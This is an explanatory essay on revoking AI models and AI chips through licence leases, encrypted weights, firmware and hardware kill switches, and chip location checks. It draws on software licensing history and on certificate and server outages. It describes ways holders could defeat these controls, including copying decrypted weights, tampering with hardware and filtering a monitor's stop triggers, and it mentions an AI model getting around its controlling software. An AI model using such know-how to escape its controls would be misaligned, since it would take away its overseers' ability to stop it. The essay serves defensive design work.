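NVIDIA's virtual GPU software lets several virtual machines share a graphics chip. For some uses, it has no technical licence check and relies on the licence agreement. NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* says that the software's status tool then reports the product as licensed even if the customer has never obtained a licence from the server. Where the software does enforce licensing, an unlicensed machine starts at full speed, slows down after 20 minutes and loses more performance after 24 hours.

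Vendors also know that a skilled customer can remove the check and share the altered copy with people who could not remove it themselves.

A company that uses an altered copy risks a lawsuit, loses technical support, and may install malicious code. The vendor loses little to the people who use one anyway, since many of them would never have bought the program. But a paying customer who can't open a file before a deadline may switch to a competitor. A vendor is therefore usually better off letting a few people use the software for free than locking out one who has paid.

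### What carries over to AI

Suppose 100 organisations hold copies of a program and three of them remove its licence check. The vendor still collects 97 per cent of its fees. Now suppose the copies are of an AI model that the developer wants to withdraw because it can help people design biological weapons. Even if 97 holders comply, the other three may be the people the developer was worried about.

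If someone defeats a licence check, the software vendor can also put a stronger one in the next version, which customers will want for its new features and security fixes, and can sue those who keep using the old version. The holder of a dangerous model may not need a next version, and a lawsuit after an attack comes too late to prevent it.

Many AI revocations won't involve an enemy, though, because a hospital with a faulty image sorter wants it to stop. The main risks are then that the order doesn't reach every machine or that a fault in the licence system stops a working copy. Commercial vendors have long experience with both problems, and an AI developer can borrow several of their methods:

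- A signed licence can specify the machine, the model version and the expiry date.
- A copy can try to renew many times during each lease, as KMS does, so that one missed check-in has no effect.
- The server's reply can contain instructions, as Adobe's does. It might tell the hospital's copy to stop sorting chest scans but continue with hands and feet.
- An isolated customer can have its own licence server, provided that the server's authority also expires and the developer has to renew it.

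Reduced functionality is harder to apply to AI models. Microsoft can let unlicensed users keep viewing and printing documents because this does Microsoft no harm. A general-purpose model has no function that is so obviously safe to leave on, and slowing the model down, as NVIDIA does with unlicensed machines, would only delay the same answers.

Advance warning of a shutdown gives a hospital time to arrange a replacement, but it also gives a hostile holder time to copy the weights. A developer could give notice when a contract is ending and none when it suspects misuse. Even without notice, the holder would see that its renewal had been refused and would have the rest of the lease to react.

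Long grace periods and customer-chosen leases are unsuitable for a dangerous model. If Adobe's annual terms applied to a model withdrawn on January 1, a holder who had checked in that morning and then disconnected could use it until May 10. Even a one-hour lease would not help if the holder could remove the check. To guard against such a holder, the developer has to keep the weights on its own servers or put the check in hardware that the holder can't easily alter.

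## Tying an AI model or its chips to a licence

An AI developer can put a licence check in the program that runs the model, or encrypt the weights and control who receives the key. A government can also require a licence for the chips. A check closer to the hardware is harder to remove, but more companies have to cooperate to install it.

### Serving software that asks for a lease

Suppose the vendor installs its image sorter on a server at the hospital. The weights are in a file on the server's disk, and the serving software won't load them without a lease.

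1. The program starts and calculates a digital fingerprint of the weights file, which identifies the exact version of the model.
2. It sends the verification server the fingerprint, the hospital's customer number, the machine's identifier and a fresh random number.
3. If the vendor has not revoked that customer, machine or version, the server returns a signed lease with the same details and an expiry time.
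4. The program checks the lease and copies the weights from the disk into the memory of the AI chips.
5. The program keeps renewing the lease while it runs. If the lease expires, it stops accepting images and erases the weights from the chips' memory.

Office software can often get by with checking its licence only at launch. A secretary opens Word every morning, so that check catches a revoked licence within a day. Software that serves an AI model may run for months without a restart, and if it checked only when loading the weights, a revoked model could keep working until the next restart.

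The vendor also has to decide how often the program checks its lease. Sorting an X-ray takes seconds, so a check between images is enough. An AI agent may work on one task for hours, and if the program checks only between tasks, a revoked agent will finish the one it has started. Checking more often stops a revoked agent sooner but may leave a task incomplete, for example with only half of the week's appointments moved.

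A lease in the serving software needs no special hardware, and the vendor can add it with an ordinary update. It works well for a hospital that wants its faulty sorter to stop. But an administrator can still copy the weights file and open it with other software. The vendor can store the weights in an unusual format, but its own program must be able to read them, so a skilled person can study the program and work out the format.

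### Encrypted weights and a key server

The vendor can make the copied file useless by encrypting the weights before delivery. The vendor keeps the key on a *key server*, which releases the key only to a machine that passes remote attestation.

1. The hospital's machine starts the vendor's serving program in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that the processor closes to everything else on the machine, including its administrator.
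2. The key server sends the machine a fresh random number.
3. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program in the protected area. It signs the fingerprint and the random number with a private key that its manufacturer put there.
4. The key server checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. It also checks that the fingerprint belongs to an approved program and that the hospital still has permission.
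5. The key server encrypts the model's key so that only the protected area can read it, and sends it.
6. The program decrypts the weights and loads them into the AI chips, which need a protected area of their own. NVIDIA's data-centre chips have had one since the H100.

If the administrator edits the program to skip the lease check, its fingerprint changes and the key server withholds the key. If the administrator opens the encrypted file with a different program, the contents look like random numbers.

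Withdrawing permission has no effect on a key that the key server has already released. Suppose the hospital's machine receives the key at 8 a.m. and the vendor revokes permission at 9 a.m. The key is still in protected memory, along with the decrypted weights, so the model keeps running. Erasing only the key would not stop the model, because the program doesn't need the key after decrypting the weights. The key server can refuse the next request, but the machine may not make one until somebody restarts it.

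The vendor can therefore write the approved program to erase the key and the weights when a lease expires. The hospital cannot remove that instruction without changing the program's fingerprint. The program also needs a clock that the administrator cannot set back. It can get a signed time from the key server at each renewal and use a counter inside the processor between renewals.

Some protected areas can save a secret to disk in a form that only the same program on the same chip can read. This speeds up restarts, but a revoked copy could restart without contacting the key server. The vendor should approve only programs that never save the model's key.

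This method adds the chip's manufacturer to the revocation channel, because the vendor relies on the manufacturer's records to recognise genuine chips. The method also depends on the approved program, the processor and the AI chip to keep the weights from leaking. Researchers with physical access to a machine have extracted secrets from protected areas several times. The manufacturer can then fix the flaw or stop vouching for the affected chips, but an attacker who has already copied the decrypted weights from even one machine can run the model on any computer that is large enough.

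### Operating licences for chips

A key server cannot stop someone who already has the unencrypted weights from running the model. That person still needs chips, though, and several researchers have proposed licensing the chips.

In January 2024 Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed *operating licences* for data-centre AI chips in a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Each chip would need its licence renewed periodically, and a regulator could refuse to renew it if someone had smuggled the chip or broken the rules for using it. They presented the licences as an alternative to secret monitoring and back doors.

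Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) credits that report and a study by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues with the idea, which it calls offline licensing. Petrie wanted a version that would work on chips companies had already bought. The licence check would be in the *firmware*, the low-level software that starts and manages a chip, so the manufacturer could deliver it as an update.

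The signed licence in this design includes the chip's identity, its computing allowance and a licence number. The allowance is a number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last about six and a half days on a chip running at 1.75 billion cycles per second.

When the chip starts, it looks for a licence in its memory and checks the signature and the chip's identity. The licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before, so the owner can't use the same licence twice. If the licence passes, the chip records its number, adds the licence's allowance of cycles to a meter and starts computing. When the cycles run out, the chip looks for another licence. If there is none, it sends an error message and stops computing.

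Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long the chip has been in use. Chips probably have several clocks, which the firmware could compare to detect tampering.

The owner can store several licences on the chip to avoid interruptions. Switching the chip off forfeits the rest of the current licence, because few chips have memory that only the chip itself can rewrite. An owner might hoard licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. To prevent this, the regulator could ask for attested proof that the chip has used up its old licences before issuing more.

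### What the firmware design needs from a chip

The design depends on security features that many chips already have:

- The chip runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. Otherwise the owner could install a version without the licence check.
- *Rollback protection* makes the chip reject firmware older than a certain version, so the owner cannot go back to a signed version from before the check existed.
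- Protected memory stores the chip's identity and the number of the last licence it used. A chip without such memory could instead request a new licence each time it starts.

NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 mentions signed firmware and rollback protection. Petrie inferred that the chip also has protected memory, because rollback protection has to store the oldest permitted version somewhere. The brief doesn't specify how much of that memory is free, but Petrie guessed tens or hundreds of bits, each of which the chip can change only once. If a chip had 200 free bits and used one for each licence, every licence would have to last at least nine days for the chip to work for five years, so daily licences would need different hardware.

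In 2021 NVIDIA limited how fast some of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one of them. Petrie expected offline licensing to be simpler to build than the mining limit, because the chip would not have to distinguish one kind of work from another. But if the manufacturer made a similar mistake and signed faulty firmware, an owner who installed it and refused later updates could exploit the fault indefinitely.

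The paper describes a design but no working prototype. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, but had no access to the chips' internal designs, which manufacturers don't publish. Owners of existing chips would also have to install the update. A government could order them to, or favour those who do when they next apply to buy chips.

Petrie acknowledged that someone could bypass the firmware by tampering with the hardware. The hope was that this would be too expensive and unreliable to repeat on thousands of chips. An attacker would have to break into each chip separately to unlock it, but can release an encrypted model for good by breaking into one machine that holds it.

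That protects better against training a model than against running one. Petrie aimed to stop unregulated training, and training a leading model takes many thousands of chips. Running a finished model may take only about ten, few enough for an attacker to work on each by hand.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip design that would be much harder to tamper with. The design spreads thousands of small circuits, called *security blocks*, across the chip. Each block is a separate dead man's switch that does a small job the chip can't work without, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops doing it when its permission runs out.

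An attacker who unlocks one block gains almost nothing, because the others still make the chip's calculations fail. The attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. Petrie observes that this reverses the usual problem in computer security, where an attacker needs to succeed only once.

Each block needs its own licence, so the chip's owner has to send the licensing authority a random number from every block. Together the numbers come to only about ten kilobytes per chip, but the operator of an isolated data centre may not want to send out any data it cannot read.

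Petrie uses published circuit designs to estimate how many transistors the blocks would need. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, the basic units of a digital circuit, with about four transistors each. With its other parts, a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks need 400 million. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the blocks would use about half a per cent of them.

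Petrie suggests mixing several types of block on each chip, so that one flaw would not unlock every block. In one type, which uses no cryptography, the factory writes 10,000 secret bits into the block and gives the licensing authority a copy. For each licence, the block picks 50 positions at random, and the authority has to supply the bits stored there.

A block of this type that renews its licence monthly, with some extra renewals after restarts, might use 100 licences in five years. Someone who saw all of them would learn at most 5,000 of the 10,000 bits. The next licence would require another 50 bits, of which that person would know about 25 and have to guess the rest. The unknown bits have about 34 million possible combinations, and trying them all at one guess per second would take about a year.

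These are calculations, and Petrie did not build a chip. New hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture, and the blocks would complicate the physical layout. A fault in the blocks could also stop a chip whose owner is entitled to use it. The manufacturer couldn't fix that with an update, because the circuits are permanent.

Older chips would also remain in use. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. If that growth continued and every new chip had security blocks, chips without them would still supply half the total after ten months and an eighth after thirty.

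### A trigger from outside the chip

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a senior thesis at Princeton, describes a circuit that can stop a chip on command. A trusted monitor outside the chip sends an encrypted 64-byte message called a trigger. The circuit scans data on its way to the chip's memory, at a point hidden from the operating system and the AI model. When it finds a trigger, it checks the message using a secret key on the chip and a counter that prevents anyone from replaying an old message. A valid trigger disables or slows computing, and another can restore it.

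Forzani wrote the circuit in the form engineers use to design chips and tested it with two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The circuit accepted genuine triggers and rejected replayed ones. Checking a trigger took about 1,376 clock cycles, or less than a millionth of a second at 1.75 billion cycles per second. The circuit takes up less than a millionth of the chip's area. Petrie's 10,000 blocks would need at least 5,000 times as much area.

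Much of that difference comes from the choice of opponent. Forzani's circuit should stop an AI model that has got around the software meant to control it. It offers less protection against the chip's owner, who could disconnect the monitor or filter out its messages.

Forzani tried to make such filtering harder by hiding the trigger in ordinary-looking sentences that only a language model could decode. But the sentences were unusual enough for a statistical test to detect, and decoding them left a recognisable pattern in the chip's activity. Forzani's circuit also stores a secret key, while the main type of block in Petrie's design stores only a public key. If many chips shared that secret key, someone who extracted it from one could send stop orders to the others.

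### What each lock can stop

A *model lock*, such as a key server, revokes one model, while a *chip lock* stops whatever the chip is running. Suppose the server in the hospital's basement also transcribes doctors' notes and checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations. If the image sorter is faulty, a model lock stops only the sorter, but a chip lock stops all three programs.

| Situation | What a model lock can do | What a chip lock can do |
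|---|---|---|
| A hospital's model is faulty | Stop that model | Stop every program on the hospital's AI chips |
| Someone publishes the unencrypted weights | Nothing | Stop the model on any chip that the regulator refuses to license |
| Smugglers take chips abroad | Nothing, unless they run a locked model | Stop the chips when their licences run out |
| A developer trains a dangerous new model | Nothing, because the developer has the unencrypted weights | Stop the training |

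To stop a stolen model with a chip lock, a regulator has to know which chips are running it. Otherwise, the regulator can only stop the chips it suspects, along with all their other work, or stop licensing chips altogether. Cloud companies make this harder because one data centre may serve thousands of customers.

Petrie suggests that future licences could permit a chip to run only particular weights. A chip lock could then target individual models as precisely as a model lock does. The licence would have to list the models it allows, because users could easily evade a ban on one model by changing a single weight. Anyone who trained or adjusted a model would then need approval before running the new version.

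### NVIDIA's objection

NVIDIA, which designs most of the world's AI chips, rejected built-in kill switches in a 2025 blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that such a switch would be a "gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure. The post lists machines that contain NVIDIA chips, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars.

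NVIDIA's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted messages but gave the government a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and NVIDIA says the chip's existence made people trust the systems less.

Unlike the Clipper Chip, offline licensing does not let the government or anyone else read the owner's data. A licence only permits a chip to compute. It need not be secret either, since the owner requests each licence and loads it onto the chip. Petrie thought most owners would prefer offline licensing to a system that let regulators monitor and control their chips remotely. A law could also cover only chips for AI data centres, which would exempt self-driving cars and other products, though some hospitals would still depend on the chips it covered.

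The argument about a single point of failure is harder to answer. Petrie's thousands of blocks make it difficult for an owner to unlock a chip, but all the blocks depend on the authority's private keys. Petrie acknowledges that if an attacker destroyed every copy of those keys, the chips would stop permanently. The proposed defences are backups in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several organisations must sign each licence.

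Owners already depend on a similar key, because their chips accept any firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Someone who stole that key could make malicious firmware look genuine. But an owner can usually decline a firmware update and keep using the chip, whereas a licensed chip stops working unless a new licence arrives.

NVIDIA accepts remote controls such as "find my phone" and remote wipe, which it describes as optional software that the user controls, but it objects to a switch that works against the user's wishes. Supporters of chip licensing want such a switch because an optional one would not stop a smuggler. Better engineering could reduce the security risks but would not settle this disagreement.

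### Countries that buy the chips

Foreign buyers worry about who would control a kill switch. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, demanded documents about an alleged back door in the H20, a data-centre chip that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* describes Reber's post as a reply to those accusations. The Pentagon raised a similar worry in 2026, when it argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation.

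American supporters of chip controls answer that buyers would also benefit. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) argued that better ways to detect smuggling could make export rules more flexible and allow larger shipments to partner countries. Petrie likewise suggested that manufacturers might be able to sell licensed chips to customers who could not otherwise buy them.

That offer is attractive to a buyer who could otherwise get no chips, but a buyer with another supplier may prefer a slower chip that no foreign government can switch off. If many buyers made that choice, the United States would lose both the sales and its control over those buyers' chips.

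### Location checks and the law in December 2026

US lawmakers are close to requiring a much milder measure, which would help officials find smuggled chips but not disable them. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026, according to its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would cost the federal government $12 million by 2031, if Congress provided the money.

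In June, Huizenga (2026) proposed *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* to the annual defence bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips, meaning a reliable way to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted them. On-site inspections, periodic statements from a trusted company and electronic location checks would all qualify.

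Huizenga's text also states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that may limit what a chip can do, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a device work only in certain places.) However, the clause does not expressly forbid a kill switch. The department would later study stronger protections, including ways to prevent unauthorised use. It could waive the rules if they made it too hard for American companies to compete.

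An electronic location check measures how quickly a chip replies to a signal from a trusted server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concluded that such checks, backed by physical inspections, are the most practical way to track chips. CSET wrote that the checks would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that they had significant shortcomings, which had received too little attention. It recommended that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

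The industry has disagreed about whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA staff had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said the staff never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

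On November 30 NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence. The software lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips to US government auditors. NVIDIA introduced it in 2025, and it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the programme was a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

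Three days later Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the defence bill, which Politico called a "significant endorsement" (quoted in Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Beijing had denounced the three bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

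As of December 4, Congress had not voted on the combined bill, and its leaders expected to release the text within days. Faisal says the Chip Security Act's part of the bill would require location tracking or inventory monitoring. Officials may then learn that a chip has disappeared from an approved data centre, but the chip will keep working for whoever has it unless someone recovers it or it has a built-in licence check.

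## How long a licence should last, and what happens when the server is down

A vendor has to decide how long each lease lasts, whether it puts its licence check in a program, a key server or a chip. A long lease lets a customer disconnect a revoked copy and keep using it, but with a short lease, a broken server can stop customers who have done nothing wrong.

### The arithmetic of a lease

Suppose each lease lasts L hours and each copy of the model requests a new one every R hours. If a copy can't reach the server, it retries every few seconds and stops running when its lease runs out. If the vendor has revoked a copy, the server sends a stop order at that copy's next check-in.

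A connected copy that complies with a revocation stops within R hours of it, because it checks in at least every R hours. A disconnected copy that renewed just before the revocation can run for another L hours.

Now suppose the server fails. A copy that has just renewed has L hours left, while one that was about to renew has only L − R. If the check-ins are spread evenly over time, the copies' remaining hours are spread evenly between those two values. The effect of an outage of D hours then depends on its length:

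- If D is less than L − R, no copy stops.
- If D is between L − R and L, the share of copies that stop is (D − (L − R)) / R.
- If D is L or more, every copy stops.

With a 72-hour lease and hourly check-ins, a 71-hour outage stops no copies, but a disconnected copy can keep running for up to three days. With a two-hour lease and a check-in every ten minutes, each copy has between 110 and 120 minutes left when the server fails. A 115-minute outage stops the half with less than 115 minutes left.

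Service contracts often guarantee that a server will be available 99.9 per cent of the time, which allows 8.76 hours of downtime a year.

| | L = 72 hours, R = 1 hour | L = 2 hours, R = 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A connected copy stops within | 1 hour | 10 minutes |
| A disconnected copy can run for up to | 72 hours | 2 hours |
| No copy stops in an outage of up to | 71 hours | 110 minutes |
| One outage of 8.76 hours | Stops nobody | Stops every copy for nearly 7 hours |

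If the same 8.76 hours were split into twelve 44-minute outages, they would stop nobody under either lease. A vendor therefore needs to estimate its longest outage, which an availability percentage does not show.

Checking in more often helps with both kinds of error. If copies held two-hour leases and renewed them every minute instead of every ten, they could all survive an outage of 119 minutes, and a connected copy would stop within a minute of revocation. This adds traffic, but 100,000 copies checking in every minute would send only about 1,700 requests a second.

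Lease length is harder to choose. L − R has to be longer than the outage, so a fail-closed copy can keep running through a day-long server outage only if a disconnected copy can also run for more than a day.

Frequent check-ins also make the copies stop almost together during an outage. With the 72-hour lease, every copy keeps running for 71 hours after the server goes down, and then they all stop within the next hour. The vendor could vary the leases between, say, 60 and 84 hours, so that a few copies stop early and alert anyone who has missed the problem. A disconnected copy could then run for up to 84 hours instead of 72.

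In these formulas, D is the whole time a copy cannot renew, whatever the reason. If a digger cuts the hospital's cable, the outage counts towards D even though the vendor's server is working. D also includes the time it takes to find a fault, repair it and get the repair to customers.

### A server that gave the wrong answer

On a Friday in August 2007, someone at Microsoft accidentally put unfinished code on the servers that check whether copies of Windows are genuine, and the servers began rejecting valid copies. Staff removed the code in less than half an hour. This fixed activation, which checks newly installed copies, but not validation, which later checks copies already in use. Staff had expected the removal to fix both, and they had no monitoring to show that validation was still failing.

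Microsoft's *update on validation issues* says the failure lasted from about 3:30 p.m. until 11:15 the next morning, nearly 20 hours, and affected fewer than 12,000 systems. Those computers lost some features and displayed a message saying Windows was not genuine. One customer, a software consultant in Germany, assumed someone had stolen the licence key and accused their own son and their daughter's friend.

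Microsoft had designed the system to fail open, meaning that every copy would pass if the servers were down. But Microsoft's *So what happened?* explains that the servers were running and answered incorrectly, so the fail-open rule never applied.

A long lease would not protect against this kind of error if every rejection stopped a copy at once. An AI vendor's server should therefore return an error when it can't read a customer's details, and the copy should keep running until its lease ends. Only a signed order that specifies the customer, machine or version should stop a copy early. With a 72-hour lease, staff would have about three days to notice that the server was wrongly refusing renewals.

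### Expired certificates

At 4:30 a.m. on December 6, 2018, a certificate expired in software that the Swedish company Ericsson had supplied to O2, a British mobile network. A *certificate* is a signed statement that links a public key to its owner, and it normally has an expiry date. When this one expired, the software failed and O2's customers lost mobile data.

In its decision *O2 network outage* (2019), the UK communications regulator Ofcom says the outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers. Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018) reports that the outage also affected some British health service trusts and users of SoftBank, a Japanese network.

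The system failed closed. O2's incident team started work within 20 minutes but took about 12 hours to find a fix. O2 then restored service in stages so that returning customers would not overload the network. A verification server could also be overloaded after an outage, so copies should wait a random time between attempts to avoid all reaching it at once.

Ofcom found that O2 had not broken its legal duties. Ericsson had written the certificate into the software's code, and nobody had told O2 of the risk. O2's tests were not designed to find such an error. A hospital that buys an AI system could have the same problem if a supplier's component contains an expiry date that the vendor does not know about.

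Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, did know when its certificate would expire. Firefox runs an add-on, such as an ad blocker, only if it has a valid signature from Mozilla. Nearly all add-ons relied on one shared certificate, which expired on the evening of May 3, 2019, California time. According to *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019), Mozilla had already generated a replacement, but nobody foresaw that almost every add-on would stop working for millions of users.

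Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) acknowledged that some staff had misunderstood which certificates Firefox checked, and that the testing plan did not cover expiry or how the browser would behave on future dates. Firefox failed closed, but not everywhere at once, because each browser rechecked its add-ons about every 24 hours, on its own schedule. Mozilla used the delay to send browsers an instruction to skip the check.

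The permanent repair took longer. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) reports that an engineer had to drive to the secure site where the company keeps its main signing key offline. The first few attempts produced the wrong certificate, and each took an hour or two to test. Mozilla began distributing a fix in less than nine hours, but most users waited another six to twelve hours to receive it, partly because Firefox checked for such fixes only every six hours. The fix also did not reach people who had turned off the system that delivered it, and some users lost data stored by their add-ons.

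An AI vendor's signing certificate can expire before the leases signed with it. If the hospitals' programs check the certificate as well as the lease, they may all stop when it expires, even with 70 hours left on their leases. The vendor should stop signing leases with a certificate at least L hours before it expires, so that every lease runs out first. It can test this by setting a spare machine's clock forward. It also needs a way to deliver repairs that does not depend on the failed check.

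### A server that was reachable but broken

When someone opens an app on a Mac, the computer may check with an Apple server whether the developer's certificate is still valid. On November 12, 2020, that server malfunctioned, and many people could not open their apps for several hours. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020) reports that millions of users were affected.

Apple had built the check to fail open if the Mac was offline or something blocked the route to the server. But the server was still reachable, so Macs waited for answers and the apps hung, which meant that in practice the check failed closed. Jeff Johnson, a Mac developer, found that blocking the connection to Apple solved the problem, according to *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020).

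Apple blamed a configuration error that stopped Macs from storing the server's answers, and said a separate fault in its content delivery network, which distributes data to users, made the problem worse. iPhone in Canada's *Apple Responds to macOS Privacy Concerns* says Apple fixed the problem by letting Macs store each answer for longer. The storage time appears to have risen from five minutes to 12 hours, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Checks on executable code in Catalina and Big Sur* (2020).

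That change effectively made the lease 144 times as long. Macs became less dependent on the server, but a Mac that had just checked an app could keep accepting it for half a day after Apple revoked the developer's certificate. Revocation still took effect much faster than with Apple's older method, a list of revoked certificates that it updated every couple of weeks.

An AI system that fails open also needs a time limit on each request. If the server has not replied within a few seconds, the system should carry on as if the server were down. A fail-closed system should renew its lease in the background, so that a slow server does not hold up a hospital's X-rays while the current lease is still valid.

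### What websites learned about revocation

Websites have dealt with these problems on a much larger scale. A secure website has a certificate from an organisation called a *certificate authority*. If someone steals the site's private key, the authority can revoke the certificate. Browsers can check for this by querying the authority's server or by downloading a list of revoked certificates.

The main browsers used to ask the authority's server, but they opened the website anyway if no answer came. Adam Langley, an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, explained why in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (ImperialViolet, 2012). Some public networks block everything except a sign-in page until the user signs in, so a browser that insisted on an answer could not have opened that page. If an authority's server had failed, the browser would also have blocked every website that depended on that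 authority.

However, an attacker who could intercept a victim's connection to a website could usually block the check too. Langley compared the checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". They also took nearly a second on average and revealed to the authority which websites people visited.

Instead of relying on a live check, Chrome's developers decided to send browsers a list of important revocations through the existing update system. An attacker then has to block every update from the moment of revocation, whereas they can defeat a live check by blocking traffic only during the attack. The same approach would help an AI vendor against an outsider who occasionally interferes with a hospital's connection, but not against the hospital's own administrator, who can block updates permanently.

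Most browsers still connect to a site if the status server doesn't answer, according to *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025). Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, closed its status server in August 2025 and now publishes revocations only as lists. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason. The service also took considerable resources to run, handling about 340 billion requests a month at its peak that year.

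The industry now relies more on expiry. In April 2025 certificate authorities and browser makers voted to cut the maximum life of a website certificate from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. No one voted against the change, though five authorities abstained. The limit is already 200 days and will fall to 100 in March 2027, according to *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025). The CA/Browser Forum proposal, *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), argues that revocation depends on several parties acting and often comes late or not at all, while expiry dates are "incredibly reliable".

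*Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) examined about 675,000 website certificates that were still valid after the domain's registration had lapsed. The former owner of such a domain may be able to impersonate whoever registers it next. Certificate authorities never revoked 96 per cent of these certificates, which therefore stayed valid until they expired.

In January 2026 Let's Encrypt made certificates that last only 160 hours available to everyone. McPherrin (2026) wrote in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* that they reduce reliance on revocation. ISRG, the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, wrote in *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert* that they don't include an address where a browser could check whether they have been revoked. A website that uses them therefore has a lease that expires but can't be cancelled early.

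Short-lived certificates make websites more dependent on the authorities that issue them. *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (2025) found that seven authorities had issued 84 per cent of 214,282 certificates, and it warned that short lifetimes could endanger websites if an authority went down.

Let's Encrypt had such an interruption on May 8, 2026, when it stopped issuing certificates because some might have broken industry rules. It resumed after changing its configuration, according to Let's Encrypt's *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026). Josh Aas, who runs Let's Encrypt, wrote on Hacker News that a few hours of downtime is no problem for six-day certificates, because websites should renew them every three days. With L at 160 hours and R at 72, the formula shows that no website loses its certificate in an outage of up to 88 hours.

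An AI vendor can copy the short lifetimes and early renewal of web certificates. Expiry works well on the web because visitors' browsers enforce it, so a website's owner can't make an expired certificate work by changing the website. But the holder's own machine enforces an AI model's lease, so the lease is only as reliable as the protection against tampering on that machine.

### Choosing the length

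To choose L, a vendor needs to estimate T, the longest outage its customers must be able to survive, and H, the longest time the vendor can accept a revoked copy running after someone disconnects that copy. L must be at least T + R and no more than H.

The failures at Microsoft, O2 and Mozilla all took most of a day to repair for most users. A vendor that wants a margin might set T at 48 hours. If the hospital's copy checks in hourly, its lease must last at least 49 hours. Few hospitals would hide a faulty image sorter, so the vendor might accept a disconnected one running for a week. Any lease from 49 to 168 hours would then work, and 72 hours is a reasonable choice.

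For a model that could help someone build a weapon, H might be one hour. If T is still 48 hours, no lease meets both requirements. The vendor can accept that outages will stop legitimate customers, reduce T (for example, by running several verification servers), or keep the model on its own servers and not hand out copies.

Another way to reduce T is to deliver leases by a different route. Petrie recommends that licences for AI chips last long enough, perhaps days, for someone to restore communication. The emergency plan could include satellite links or carrying storage devices to the data centre. If a courier can reach every customer within 24 hours, a lease only has to cover those 24 hours plus the time it takes to decide to send one.

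The values below are illustrations, and a vendor would have to adjust them to its own customers.

| Use | Lease | Why | When the lease runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consumer chatbot on a cloud partner's servers | 2 hours | An interruption is usually only a nuisance | It shows an error message |
| A chatbot on a phone | 7 days | Most phones connect daily, but some owners travel | It stops until the phone connects |
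| A hospital's image sorter | 72 hours | A wrongful shutdown can delay urgent care | X-rays go to radiologists in order of arrival |
| A system that controls a power grid | 30 days | A blackout can also cut the link to the server | It recommends actions but cannot carry them out |
| A model that could help build weapons | 1 hour or less | Even brief misuse could be catastrophic | It stops completely |

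The grid's lease is long because a storm that brings down power lines may also bring down communications. With a short lease, the control system could then lose its licence when operators need it most. A verification server on the operator's own network would reduce that risk. The 30-day lease also depends on the vendor knowing the operator and being able to send someone to the control room if it has to revoke the system.

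### When to degrade instead of stopping

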